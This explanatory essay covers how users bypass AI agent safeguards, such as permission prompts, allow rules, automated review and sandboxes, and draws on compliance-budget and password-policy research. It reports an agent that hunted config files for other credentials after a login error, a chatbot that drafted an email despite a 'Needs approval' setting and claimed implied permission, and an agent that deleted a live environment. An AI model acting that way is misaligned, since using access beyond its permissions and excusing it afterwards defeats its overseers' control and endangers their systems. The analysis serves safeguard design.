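# How users route around restrictive AI agent safeguards and what that costs

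## Agent safeguards and the ways users get around them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions for a user and carries them out with tools, which are ordinary programs such as a command line, a file editor or a browser. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) classifies software as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. Both commercial products and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines can meet this definition. The agent has the privileges of the person who runs it, so a mistake can delete that person's files or send them to a stranger.

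Vendors and employers therefore limit what agents may do and who may use them. Limits meant to prevent harm are safeguards. Safeguards slow work down, and some people find ways around them. A workaround is a legitimate user's way of getting work done that avoids a safeguard or makes it ineffective. This user wants to finish the work and would prefer to cause no harm, whereas an attacker wants what the safeguard is meant to prevent. Agents that get around blocks on their own are a separate problem. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent that hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials.

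### One coding task, from request to command

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and send the corrected code to the team's shared code repository. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents its permission system in detail.

The model receives the request and proposes an action, perhaps reading the test file. The program around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. Most safeguards apply between the proposal and the execution. Reading a file inside the project needs no approval, but running the tests does, at least in Manual mode. In that mode, the screen shows the developer the command `npm test`, the description "Run the test suite" and a question about whether to proceed. This is a permission prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse one action before the agent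 takes it.

Besides yes and no, the prompt offers "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that start with `npm test`. Choosing it adds an allow rule to a settings file, which lets a class of actions run without a prompt. The rule still applies in later sessions on the same project. What the rule permits depends on its wording. A rule for `git log` commands lets the agent look through the project's history, while a rule for all `git` commands lets it do anything the version-control program can do.

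Deny rules block actions and take precedence over allow rules. If a deny rule names a whole tool, the model no longer receives that tool and cannot propose using it. An administrator can place deny rules in managed settings that the developer cannot override.

In automated review, a second model checks each action in the user's place and allows, blocks or escalates it. Anthropic now uses automated review by default in interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows most reads and most edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model. Automated review would normally allow the developer's last step, pushing the corrected code to the repository, but not a forced push, which can overwrite the shared history. After a block, the agent looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code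 goes back to asking the user.

A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. It does not depend on anyone judging whether a particular command is wise, because no command can upload anything from a sandbox without network access. The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask for approval.

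*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without approval. The other 720 crossed its boundary, and under manual approval each would have interrupted somebody. Automated review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked. The proportions vary with the kind of work and the width of the sandbox. The boundary matters to the user because a narrower sandbox means more crossings that a person or an automated reviewer has to approve or refuse.

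Organisations can also ban an agent before staff install it. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises had warned staff against installing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on office devices. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), some employees were also banned from having it on personal phones that used the company's network.

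### What the products let a user choose

Products differ in how much control users have over these safeguards. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and examines five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. It classifies systems by how the user states a policy (specification), how the system turns that statement into an internal rule (derivation), and how it catches violations while the agent runs (enforcement). The saved `npm test` rule is a simple case in which the user picks from fixed options, the program stores the choice as text, and ordinary code compares later commands with that text. In other systems, users write policies in plain language and a model translates them, or the system predicts a policy from the request without the user stating one.

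Twelve of the proposals are designed to reduce user effort, eleven use a formal language for their policies, and twelve enforce their policies deterministically instead of letting a language model decide. None fully achieves all three aims, but Michael and Roesner think achieving all three is feasible because several proposals already combine two.

The commercial agents did worse. Four of the five relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time, and ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode did not let users give approval in advance. Without prompts, users mostly lost control too. The researchers could not set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates. The Claude chatbot, with a tool set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, and when the researchers asked why, it said their request had implied permission. The only other settings were "Always allow"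 and "Blocked", so users could prevent this only by giving up the tool. Codex did somewhat better because it had a visible switch for automated review, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

Michael and Roesner conclude that these products often force users to choose between constant prompts and an opaque automated reviewer. Their walkthroughs date from May and June 2026 and cover closed products that change quickly, so some settings may have changed since. They examined what the interfaces offer and did not observe ordinary users. But if the choice is as narrow as they describe, a person who cannot tolerate the prompts has few options that keep a human in control.

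### Limits on the tool and limits on the environment

Permission rules apply only to the program that checks them. A developer who switches to a different agent works under that agent's rules, or under none. OpenAI (2026) describes how its administrators impose requirements on Codex that staff cannot override, and these cover Codex's desktop application, command line and editor extension. Even these strict requirements do not apply to another company's agent on the same laptop.

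Environment restrictions are part of the systems the agent acts on. With branch protection, for example, the server that hosts the repository rejects certain changes, whether they come from Claude Code, a rival agent or a developer typing by hand. Withheld credentials work the same way. An agent running as a user who has no password for the customer database cannot open it, unless someone has left a password in a file the agent can read.

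| Safeguard | What applies it | After a move to another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts and allow rules | The agent's own program | No longer apply |
| Removed function | The agent's own program | No longer applies |
| Automated review | A second model attached to the agent | No longer applies |
| Sandbox built into the agent | The agent's own program | No longer applies |
| Virtual machine around the whole session | The host computer | Still applies to whatever runs inside |
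| Ban on a named agent | The employer | Does not cover agents it leaves out |
| Branch protection | The repository's server | Still applies |
| Withheld credentials | The system that demands them | Still applies |

An incident at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, illustrates the last row. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a person there misconfigured an agent's permissions and that the agent then deleted and recreated a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. An account without permission to delete that environment would have prevented the deletion, whichever agent attempted it and even if someone had carelessly approved it.

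Environment restrictions also restrict the person. If a developer needs the production database to do the job, an employer can't withhold the password from every agent the developer might run without also withholding it from the developer. The employer can instead give the approved agent a separate account with narrower rights, but this works only while people use that agent. Anyone who runs another agent under a personal login gets the wider access back, so in practice the narrower rights limit only the approved tool.

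### Four responses to a costly safeguard

Some users comply with safeguards by reading the prompts, waiting for approvals and using only the approved agent. The safeguard then removes as much risk as its design allows, though it takes time and interrupts work, and the organisation sees nearly everything. For example, OpenAI can export users' requests, approval decisions, tool results, and allowed or refused network connections from Codex, so a security team can reconstruct what a user was trying to do when an alarm went off.

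Other users keep the safeguard but make it ineffective. Trębacz and colleagues list three ways frustrated Codex users do this: they approve commands without understanding them, write over-broad allow rules, or switch to full access. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most of those commands are probably harmless. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Such a rule excludes very little, because a Python program can start almost any other program. Full access is OpenAI's version of bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking for permission.

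The risk in these cases rises back towards what it would be with no safeguard, but perhaps not all the way. For instance, deny rules in Claude Code still block matching commands in bypass mode. The organisation also keeps its log, but the log can be misleading because an approval looks the same in it whether or not the person read the command.

A user may also switch to another tool. Technology that people use for work without their IT department's approval has long been called shadow IT, and unapproved AI tools and agents are called shadow AI. Shadow AI is common. In a 2025 global study cited by Canale and Soulis, 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. When a user switches, the approved tool's limits no longer apply, and only those enforced by the environment remain. Company data may also go to a provider with which the employer has no contract.

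When users leave the approved agent, their work also disappears from its log. Canale and Soulis built a detector for unapproved agents that shows the user a notice but blocks nothing, because, they argue, "blocking without visibility only pushes usage to less visible channels". They did not measure this effect. They mainly have in mind an employee who installs an agent to be more productive, often without knowing that a policy exists, and doesn't try to hide it. The security team still has to search for these agents, because a small script that calls a model has no installer and appears in no inventory.

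Finally, a user can stop using the agent for a task and either do it by hand or leave it undone. This removes both the agent's risk and its benefit. Whether the total risk falls depends on the task, since an update that nobody installs may leave a security hole open, and a tired person working by hand can delete the wrong folder. The organisation sees little of this, because an abandoned task may leave only a single refusal in the log, or nothing if the user expected a refusal and never asked.

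### Nominal and delivered protection

These responses create a gap between a safeguard's nominal protection, which is the risk it would remove if everyone used it as designed, and its delivered protection, which is the risk it removes given what users actually do.

A hypothetical company's agents would run 100 harmful commands a year without any safeguard. The company introduces permission prompts, and users who read every prompt carefully would catch 80% of the harmful commands, so the nominal protection is 80 commands a year. If a quarter of the work, and with it a quarter of the harmful commands, moves to an unapproved agent that never asks for permission, only 75 harmful commands come up for approval. If users read half of their prompts and approve the rest unread, they stop 80% of half of 75, which is 30 commands a year. Even this figure is generous, because it assumes the unapproved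 agent is no more dangerous than the approved one. Of the 70 harmful commands that still run, the company's log lists 45 as approved by users and omits the 25 run by the unapproved agent.

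## Why users stop complying: the compliance budget

In the hypothetical company above, users approved half of their prompts unread and took a quarter of their work to another agent. The real proportions depend on how much trouble people will go to for a rule, which researchers were studying in offices long before people worked with AI agents. In *Users Are Not The Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) found that people did undermine password systems, sometimes knowingly, but often because of how their employers had set up those systems. They argued against the view, then common in security departments, that users are careless and need controlling.

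In *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that people have a limited "compliance budget", the amount of effort they can put into following security rules. Once people use it up, they start to ignore rules they would otherwise have followed.

### From a single rule to a limit

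The model starts with one person weighing the perceived cost of following one rule against the perceived benefit. Sasse's slides on the model, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, list physical and mental effort among the costs, along with delay to the main task, the chance of failing at it and the trouble of starting it again. The person also considers possible sanctions and damage to the employer's money or reputation, but only as far as they think either is likely. Sasse adds that the perceived cost matters more than the cost an observer could measure.

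Effort accumulates across rules. A password change, a training video and forty permission prompts all use up the same budget, even if three departments imposed them without consulting each other. Moore, Ickes and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling and Analysis of Insider Compliance with Security Policy*, explain that a person who reaches the limit becomes less likely to follow any rule that takes effort, including the good ones. People who approach their limit quickly also comply less than people who approach it slowly.

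In the model's simplest form, a person follows a rule if *b* > *c* and *E* + *c* ≤ *B*, where *b* is the perceived benefit of following the rule, *c* is its perceived cost, *E* is the effort already spent on other rules and *B* is the budget. A rule can therefore fail because it doesn't seem worth following, or because other rules have already used up too much of the budget. Moore and colleagues stress that nobody does this calculation in their head. In practice, compliance also becomes less likely near the limit rather than stopping abruptly there.

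An employer can change several of these quantities, by making a rule easier to follow or persuading staff that it is worth more than they thought. Beautement and colleagues also think that organisations can shift the point at which people stop complying, and that they should save the budget for the areas where compliance matters most. A single quota for everybody would probably work badly. Pelican Crossing's *Human factors* (2009), a column on this research, reports Sasse's point that the same burden weighs differently on different people and at different times.

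### What 200 prompts a day would cost

The time users spend answering permission prompts adds up, and the total is easy to estimate. In a simulated day in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry each decided on 18 agent actions. They took 142 seconds on average for all 18, or about 7.9 seconds per decision. At that rate, a developer who uses agents all day and gets 200 prompts would spend about 26 minutes a day on them, or roughly 100 hours over a working year of 230 days. The figure of 200 is an assumption, and a developer may well be faster than Yan's participants on a familiar command and slower on a long script.

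Suppose this developer is willing to spend 15 minutes a day on prompts. That is enough time to read 114 of the 200, and the developer approves the other 86 unread. If four of the 200 are dangerous and arrive at random, the developer reads an average of 2.3 of them a day. The employer then adds allow rules that remove 100 harmless prompts, such as requests to run the tests. The remaining 100 take 13 minutes, which fits the budget, so the developer reads all four dangerous ones, even though they are no clearer or more alarming than before.

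It is generous to assume that prompts arrive at random. In the coding task described earlier, the push to the shared repository, which affects other people, comes last. If the compliance budget runs down over the day, a developer may have stopped reading prompts before the most consequential ones appear.

The gain from removing prompts is probably smaller than this arithmetic implies. When an automated reviewer handled eight of Yan's 18 actions, a different group of participants took 120 seconds to decide on the other ten, or 12 seconds each. The number of prompts fell by 44% but the time by only 16%, presumably because the reviewer had handled the easy decisions. At 12 seconds each, 15 minutes covers only 75 of the remaining 100 prompts, so the developer reads three of the four dangerous ones, which is still more than the 2.3 read before any prompts were removed.

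### Authentication fatigue

The 26 minutes don't include the disruption to users' work, which may be the larger burden. The best evidence cited here on that disruption comes from a study of logins. In *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014) asked 23 employees of a US government organisation to record every login over 24 hours, and later interviewed 22 of them. The employees recorded 528 logins, an average of 23 each, and about one in eleven went wrong. The researchers estimated that typing a username and a password that met the rules took ten seconds, so direct login time came to less than four minutes per person per day.

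These employees had reorganised their work to avoid even those four minutes. Some had refused or returned work laptops, so when they travelled, colleagues waited days for answers. Others had stopped logging in from home for short tasks and left emails and ideas until the next morning. A few said they had dropped innovative ideas because of "the battle with security" that would follow. Sasse and colleagues call this accumulated weariness authentication fatigue.

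The interviews suggest that such short tasks were a burden because they interrupted other work. One employee described leaving the desk to fetch a login token, meeting someone in the hallway, and returning with only a fuzzy memory of the message that had prompted the login. Sasse and colleagues cite research showing that switching tasks can impair concentration for the next 20 to 30 minutes. If that holds for permission prompts, a developer who gets 200 of them in an eight-hour day, about one every two and a half minutes, never fully recovers between them. Prompts may interrupt less than passwords do when the developer is watching the agent and already thinking about its work, but that advantage is lost if the developer has turned to something else while the agent runs.

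The study also supports Sasse's claim about perceived burden. Some participants asked for extra diary sheets because they expected to log in more often than the standard set allowed, and several were surprised afterwards by how low their count was. Others would rather spend several minutes looking for a piece of paper with a password on it than try to remember the password. Judged by time alone, the search would wrongly count as the more burdensome option, so the 26 minutes is at best a rough guide to how burdensome the prompts would feel.

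### When ignoring a rule is rational

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that much security advice is not worth the effort of following. In one hypothetical example, an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing it up. Spread over all users, the loss is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than that to follow every day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

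Herley's rule is that advice is worth following only if its cost is less than Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm a victim suffers. He applied this to the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He put direct phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. If all those adults spent one minute a day checking addresses, their time would cost $15.9 billion a year, valued at twice the minimum wage. In Herley's view, users who ignored the advice had judged this tradeoff correctly.

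Herley accepted that most of the advice brings some benefit, and that strong passwords are better than weak ones. He objected that experts compare the effort with the worst case, while users live with the average case, in which usually nothing happens. He therefore disagreed with Adams and Sasse about the remedy. He read them as wanting to teach users more about attacks, and replied that it was the security profession that needed educating, because it treated users' time as free.

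The same test works fairly well for deciding which permission prompts are worth reading. Suppose a harmful agent action takes ten hours to repair. At 7.9 seconds per prompt, reading them saves time only if it stops at least one such action in about 4,600 prompts. A prompt before a routine test run probably fails this test, while one before deleting a live database probably passes, because the request is rare and the loss would be far greater than ten hours. Herley's argument is therefore a reason not to ask about every action, but there is still a good case for asking about a few.

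Users also have less reason to be careful when someone else suffers the loss. Banks reimbursed most victims of online fraud, so Herley's users gained almost nothing by being careful. An agent's user is often in a similar position, because the developer spends the eight seconds reading the prompt, while the employer and its customers suffer the outage. Approving prompts unread can then be sensible for the developer but do far more harm than good overall. Herley would be right about why the developer stops reading, but that would not show that the prompt was a mistake.

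### Unofficial security practices

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) found that many employees worked around security rules while still trying to protect information, a response that the simple model of complying or giving up leaves out. The study drew on interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company. All 118 knew that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Yet 53 said that security mechanisms had blocked their work, and 43 said they had worked outside the policy in response. One employee who had no encrypted memory stick copied files onto an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards, calling this imperfect but quicker than following the policy.

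Kirlappos and colleagues call such home-made measures shadow security. The employee with the memory stick was still making an effort to protect the data, but against a risk they understood and in a way that fitted the job. The danger is false confidence, because employees are not security experts and may protect against the wrong thing. A developer who switches an agent to bypass mode might similarly copy the project folder first. The copy would help if the agent deleted the project, but not if it sent the customer list to a stranger.

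For some of these employees, compliance was impossible. Thirteen described staff using colleagues' accounts while they waited for their own. One new team member got access after about four months, when he was about to leave. Kirlappos and colleagues treat impossible rules, burdensome rules and ignorance of the rules as separate causes of non-compliance. The compliance budget explains only non-compliance with burdensome rules.

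Employees complied much better with rules that took little effort. Nineteen said they behaved securely because following a rule was almost effortless or came with something they did anyway. One was about to move to a wing with shared desks, where nobody could leave papers out overnight because somebody else might sit there in the morning.

These counts do not show how common each practice is in general. Participants volunteered through the company newsletter, so people with strong opinions on security may be over-represented. The interviewers did not press them to confess, so some infractions may have gone unmentioned.

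### How well the evidence supports a budget

None of these studies measured a compliance budget. Beautement and colleagues inferred it from 17 interviews, and Sasse's slides list measuring perceived effort as ongoing work. Sasse also co-wrote all the interview studies described so far, so they are not fully independent of each other. Moore and colleagues simulated employees with compliance budgets, but they calibrated the simulation to published findings, so its agreement with those findings isn't separate confirmation.

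The broadest evidence is Cram's 2019 meta-analysis of 95 studies, which Moore and colleagues summarise. It gives each factor's correlation with compliance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Factor | Correlation with compliance |
|---|---|
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.58 |
| Effort and other costs of complying | −0.57 |
| Beliefs about what others expect | 0.53 |
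| Support from the organisation | 0.52 |
| Certainty of detection | 0.42 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.32 |
| Expectation of punishment | 0.32 |
| Rewards | 0.09 |

Effort matters, and Moore and colleagues also cite experiments in which greater effort reduced compliance even among well-intentioned employees. This supports the model's claim that effort reduces compliance, but not its claim that all rules draw on one limited budget. People could dislike burdensome rules, and follow fewer of them, without having such a budget. The correlation for effort also varies widely by region, from −0.90 in the European studies to −0.27 in the North American ones and −0.13 in those from Asia and the Pacific. Either effort matters far more in some workplaces than in others, or the studies measured different things.

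*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use agents, describes people who became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. A used-up compliance budget would explain this, but so would habit or a deadline. People may also have learned, correctly, that nearly every prompt is harmless. Herley made a similar point about browser warnings, writing that as far as he could tell, every certificate error users saw was a false alarm.

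An experiment could separate some of these explanations. An unfamiliar-looking prompt late in the day should get people reading again if they had been ignoring prompts out of habit, but not if their compliance budget is exhausted. A morning of unrelated security chores should make people read prompts less in the afternoon if all these tasks draw on a common budget, but should make little difference if habit is the only cause. Until someone runs such comparisons, the budget is best treated as a useful way to think about total load. Removing low-value prompts is still good advice either way, since habit and false alarms also get worse with every harmless request.

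Social norms are a more awkward rival explanation, because they point to a different remedy. In the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, 57 employees said they worked out what security meant by talking to their manager or colleagues, and 20 said that colleagues' behaviour kept them careful. One had a teammate who turned the screen upside down on any computer left unlocked. Managers could also discourage care, since they too valued output above security and tolerated practices that protected output. If a manager approves every prompt unread, the team may keep doing the same even after the employer halves the number of prompts.

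### The case for enforcement

Herley's argument, applied to agents, gives employers a good reason to enforce their rules. If carelessness saves the user time but the loss falls on others, the user has too little reason to be careful, and a sanction can correct that by penalizing carelessness. This fits the compliance budget, since Sasse counts sanctions among the things people weigh. An employer also can't let each person decide which rules to follow when one bad approval could expose every customer's data.

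Cram's figures suggest that enforcement has some effect, and that the chance of being caught matters more than the size of the penalty. These are correlations, however, and a company that monitors its staff closely may also train them better. Moore and colleagues expect only modest gains from punishments and rewards. Kirlappos and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that monitoring is expensive, that widespread non-compliance leaves too many people to discipline, and that unenforced sanctions don't deter anyone. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 employees' reasons for breaking policy, likewise blames non-compliance on the conflict between security and productive work, and criticises employers who rely on prohibitions and sanctions.

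Some of these objections are weaker for agents. A program can check whether a developer has turned on bypass mode or allowed every command that begins with `python`, and an administrator can often block such settings outright. These checks take little effort and don't require disciplining anyone. Attention is much harder to enforce, because the employer usually learns that an approval was careless only after something has gone wrong, which happens too rarely and too late to make detection certain.

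Enforcing the settings can also make the attention problem worse. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that rigid technical controls may prevent unofficial practices but leave staff resentful and more resistant to the next rule. A developer who can no longer turn the prompts off still has 200 to answer and only 15 minutes for them. After that, the developer can approve the rest unread or open a different agent.

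## What forced password rules did to password security

Employers have used software to enforce password rules for decades, so researchers can measure what people do when they cannot switch a rule off. Expiry rules make people choose a new password after a fixed period, often 90 days, and composition rules require certain kinds of character, such as a capital letter, a digit and a symbol. In 2004 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended both, and federal agencies, companies and universities largely followed, according to *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024). NIST has since reversed both recommendations.

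### What the rules were meant to achieve

Composition rules are supposed to make guessing harder by enlarging the set of likely passwords. Eight lowercase letters allow about 209 billion combinations. Eight characters drawn from all 95 that a standard keyboard can type allow about 32,000 times as many. This advantage holds only if people choose the characters at random.

*User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2018) traces password expiry to a time when cracking a password took months of computing, so changing it monthly seemed likely to defeat the attempt. Expiry was also meant to eventually lock out an attacker who had obtained a password unnoticed.

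Forced password changes offer limited protection against guessing, even in theory. According to Habib and colleagues, Chiasson and van Oorschot's *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies* (2015) showed that people can no longer change passwords faster than attackers can potentially crack them. As a simple illustration, suppose passwords are chosen perfectly at random and an attacker can try every possible one in a year. Without expiry, the attack is certain to succeed within the year. If the password changes every three months, the attacker has a one in four chance in each period, so the chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%. Monthly changes reduce it to 65%, and changing the password after every guess would still leave 63%. An attacker ten times as fast would break each quarterly password before it expired, while one a hundred times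 slower would have about a 1% chance with or without expiry.

The remaining purpose of forced password changes is to lock out someone who already has the password. This works only if the new password is hard to work out from the old one.

### How users met the rules

Users mostly did only what the software checked for. NIST gives the example of a person who would have chosen "password" and is likely to choose "Password1" if the rule requires a capital letter and a digit, or "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. Attackers know this habit and try such passwords early. Apthorpe and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Komanduri and others in which rules requiring mixed characters produced more predictable passwords than a rule that only required longer ones.

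People treated expiry the same way. Schneier's *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea* (2016) quotes examples of "tarheels#1" becoming "tArheels#1" at the first forced change and "taRheels#1" at the next. In 1999, half of the respondents to Adams and Sasse's questionnaire already said they linked their passwords through a common element.

Some employers blocked small changes to old passwords, and their staff wrote passwords down instead. For *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies*, Inglesant and Sasse (2010) asked 32 staff at a university and a financial company to keep a diary of their password use for a week, then interviewed them. The university's system rejected any password it judged similar to the previous twelve. Nine of the 15 university participants admitted writing down their main password, either for the first few days or because they seldom used it. One said theirs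 was "difficult to remember, that I have to write it down". If they forgot it, a reset could take two hours to reach every system.

The financial company required changes more often, every 90 days instead of every four months, but accepted small variations on the old password. None of its 17 participants wrote down their network or PC password. The comparison is suggestive at best, because 12 of the 17 worked on the company's security team. Still, Inglesant and Sasse thought the reason was clearly that staff could keep a password they already knew and alter it slightly.

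The diaries contained 196 passwords, or 144 excluding those that the computer systems forced to be identical. Of the 144, 14 were also used for other work accounts and 17 for personal ones, and another 22 closely resembled a password used elsewhere. Only two people admitted using the same or similar passwords for everything. Passwords on shared files were often much weaker, because the policies did not cover them. Staff would pick a single word, such as the name on a passing truck, and email it to the recipient.

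### Predicting a new password from an old one

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, measured how much these small changes help an attacker. They obtained 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where everyone had to change passwords every three months. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a computer can test guesses against. The researchers first cracked as many hashes as they could by ordinary methods, which gave them old passwords to start from. Their main analysis covers the 7,752 accounts for which they had cracked at least one password that the user later replaced.

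They then compiled 534 small edits, such as swapping one digit for another, changing the case of a letter, doubling a symbol or moving the digits to the front. A program applied up to three of these edits in sequence to an old password and checked whether the result matched a later password from the same account. There are about 153 million such sequences, so the order in which the program tries them matters a lot.

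The best order needs the fewest tries on average in accounts where some sequence works. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. They used a simpler method that comes reasonably close, choosing at each step the sequence that explains the most remaining password changes. They built the order from four fifths of the accounts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every fifth.

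A single edit to an old password produced the later one in 25% of accounts, up to two edits in 37%, and up to three in 41%. A successful search took less than three seconds on average. This is the study's best-known result, and it applies to an offline attack, in which the attacker has an old password and can test unlimited guesses against something like a stolen hash or a file encrypted with the new password.

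The search is fast partly because the university used a hash that computers calculate very quickly. A slower hash would help less than one might expect, because most sequences don't apply to a given password and the program can skip them. Successful searches needed only about 8,400 guesses on average, which would take 14 minutes even at a tenth of a second per guess.

The 41% also leaves out accounts whose passwords resisted cracking. If the program had failed on every account outside the analysis, its success rate over all 10,374 accounts would have been about 31%. But the later password was not always the next one, so an attacker who held the immediately preceding password would probably have done better.

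For online attacks, where a server locks the account after a few wrong guesses, Zhang and colleagues used only the 50 most successful edits. Applying one edit at a time, they broke 17% of accounts, and the successful attacks took an average of 4.2 guesses. Later descriptions of the study often treat this average as a limit. The article that Schneier quotes reports that the program broke 17% of accounts in fewer than five attempts, and Habib and colleagues describe five guesses as the maximum. But Zhang and colleagues broke only 13% of accounts with a strict limit of five guesses, and 18% with ten guesses and edits used in combination.

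Stronger passwords did not reliably protect accounts. When the researchers sorted accounts into five groups by estimated password strength, the three-edit search broke 54% of the weakest group and 40% of the strongest. The second-weakest group had the lowest rate, at 22%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard on one good password may be unwilling to invent another, though they say this needs more testing. That explanation would fit the idea of a compliance budget. If they are right, a stricter composition rule makes an expiry rule less effective.

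### What protection expiry delivered

If everyone used password expiry as designed, each new password would be unrelated to the last, and the old one would be useless. The nominal protection against an attacker who has an old password is therefore close to 100%. The delivered protection is the share of accounts that this attacker actually fails to enter after the change.

| Attacker who holds an old password | Accounts broken | Delivered protection |
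|---|---|---|
| Offline, up to three edits | 41% | 59% |
| Offline, user known to have made such edits before | 63% | 37% |
| Online, strict limit of five guesses | 13% | 87% |
| Online, strict limit of ten guesses | 18% | 82% |

Because users make small edits to their old passwords, forced expiry loses much of its value against offline attacks. It loses much less against online guessing when the server locks accounts quickly, though an attacker who returns after each lockout would succeed somewhat more often than the online figures indicate.

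All four rows concern someone who has an old password and wants access after it expires. Expiry does not stop a thief who empties an account the same day they steal the password. Under a 90-day rule, a thief who steals a password at a random moment has an average of 45 days to use it before it changes.

Suppose thieves steal 1,000 passwords, and in 200 cases the thief wants to keep access after the next password change. Expiry stops 118 of those 200 if thieves can guess the new password offline, or 174 if they get five online guesses. That is 12% or 17% of all the thefts. Even if users behaved perfectly, expiry would stop only 20%. The 200 is an assumption, but if it is roughly right, expiry achieves little mainly because so few thieves want access for that long. Users' habits then reduce the small benefit further.

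### Little benefit or actual harm

Password expiry may achieve little without doing any damage, and there is surprisingly little evidence that it makes passwords weaker. When NIST changed its guidance in 2017, one reason it gave was that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them. Zhang and colleagues could not test this claim because they had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry.

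Habib and colleagues concluded that password expiry probably brings neither the harms that critics feared nor the benefits that supporters hoped for. They surveyed 356 people in the United States about their main workplace password. At the last change, 67% had modified their old password, and only about 24% had created a completely new one. But 66% thought the new password was about as strong as the old one, and 25% thought it was stronger. People who had to change passwords more often did not report more reuse across accounts or more frequent lockouts.

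These are self-reports from workers on an online marketplace for paid tasks, and people are poor judges of password strength. The survey also compared people in different workplaces instead of randomly changing the rule for some of them. The results show that the harm is unproven, but they don't rule it out. In the second group, 28% of those who memorised their password said they would stop memorising it if their employer introduced periodic changes.

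Writing passwords down is probably the best evidence of harm, but the effect depends on the attacker. A colleague or burglar can read a password in a desk diary, while a remote attacker cannot. At the university in Inglesant and Sasse's study, the rules may have reduced the risk from remote attackers who held old passwords and increased the risk from people in the building, but nobody measured which risk was larger.

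The time that expiry takes is easier to establish. Habib and colleagues cite an estimate, from a NIST survey of 4,573 US Department of Commerce employees, that changing passwords every 90 days took each employee 12.4 hours a year. With an average of nine passwords each, that is about 20 minutes per change, which seems high. Even a quarter of the estimated time would be a lot for a rule with so narrow a benefit, so an employer has good reason to drop the rule even without proof that it does harm.

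There is still a case for requiring occasional password changes. In *Measuring the Risk Password Reuse Poses for a University* (2023), Nisenoff, Golla and Ur used passwords leaked from other websites to guess current and past passwords at the University of Chicago. They guessed 14,161, of which 12,247 came from reuse and 1,979 from lists of common passwords, with a small overlap. The guessed passwords had been valid for a median of 6.2 years. Five years after a breach at LinkedIn became public, about half of the affected university accounts were still vulnerable. A yearly change would have ended many of these exposures, though perhaps not all, since 45% of the correct guesses were already edited versions of a leaked password.

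### How NIST reversed its advice

In 2017 NIST told organisations that they "should not" make users change passwords routinely or include particular types of characters. The current version of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) strengthens this to "shall not". It explains that users often work around demanding restrictions "counterproductively", and that other measures protect better against modern guessing attacks.

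NIST still requires some safeguards. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only proof of identity, or eight if the user also needs something else, such as a security key. The system must check each new password against a blocklist of common, expected or leaked ones, limit the number of failed logins, and force a change when there is evidence that the password is compromised.

Users can also meet length rules with weak passwords such as "passwordpassword", which has 16 characters, and this is one reason for the blocklist. But users' habits seem to weaken length rules less than complexity rules. *Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?* (2014) describes earlier findings that long passwords with few other requirements can be easier to use than conventional "strong" ones and sometimes more secure. At the University of Chicago, the number of accounts with guessable passwords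 rose for about 12 years and began to fall in late 2014, when the university raised the minimum length from eight characters to 12. Nisenoff and colleagues can show only that the fall coincided with the new minimum. A plausible reason for the fall is that many of the shorter passwords people used on other sites no longer met the minimum.

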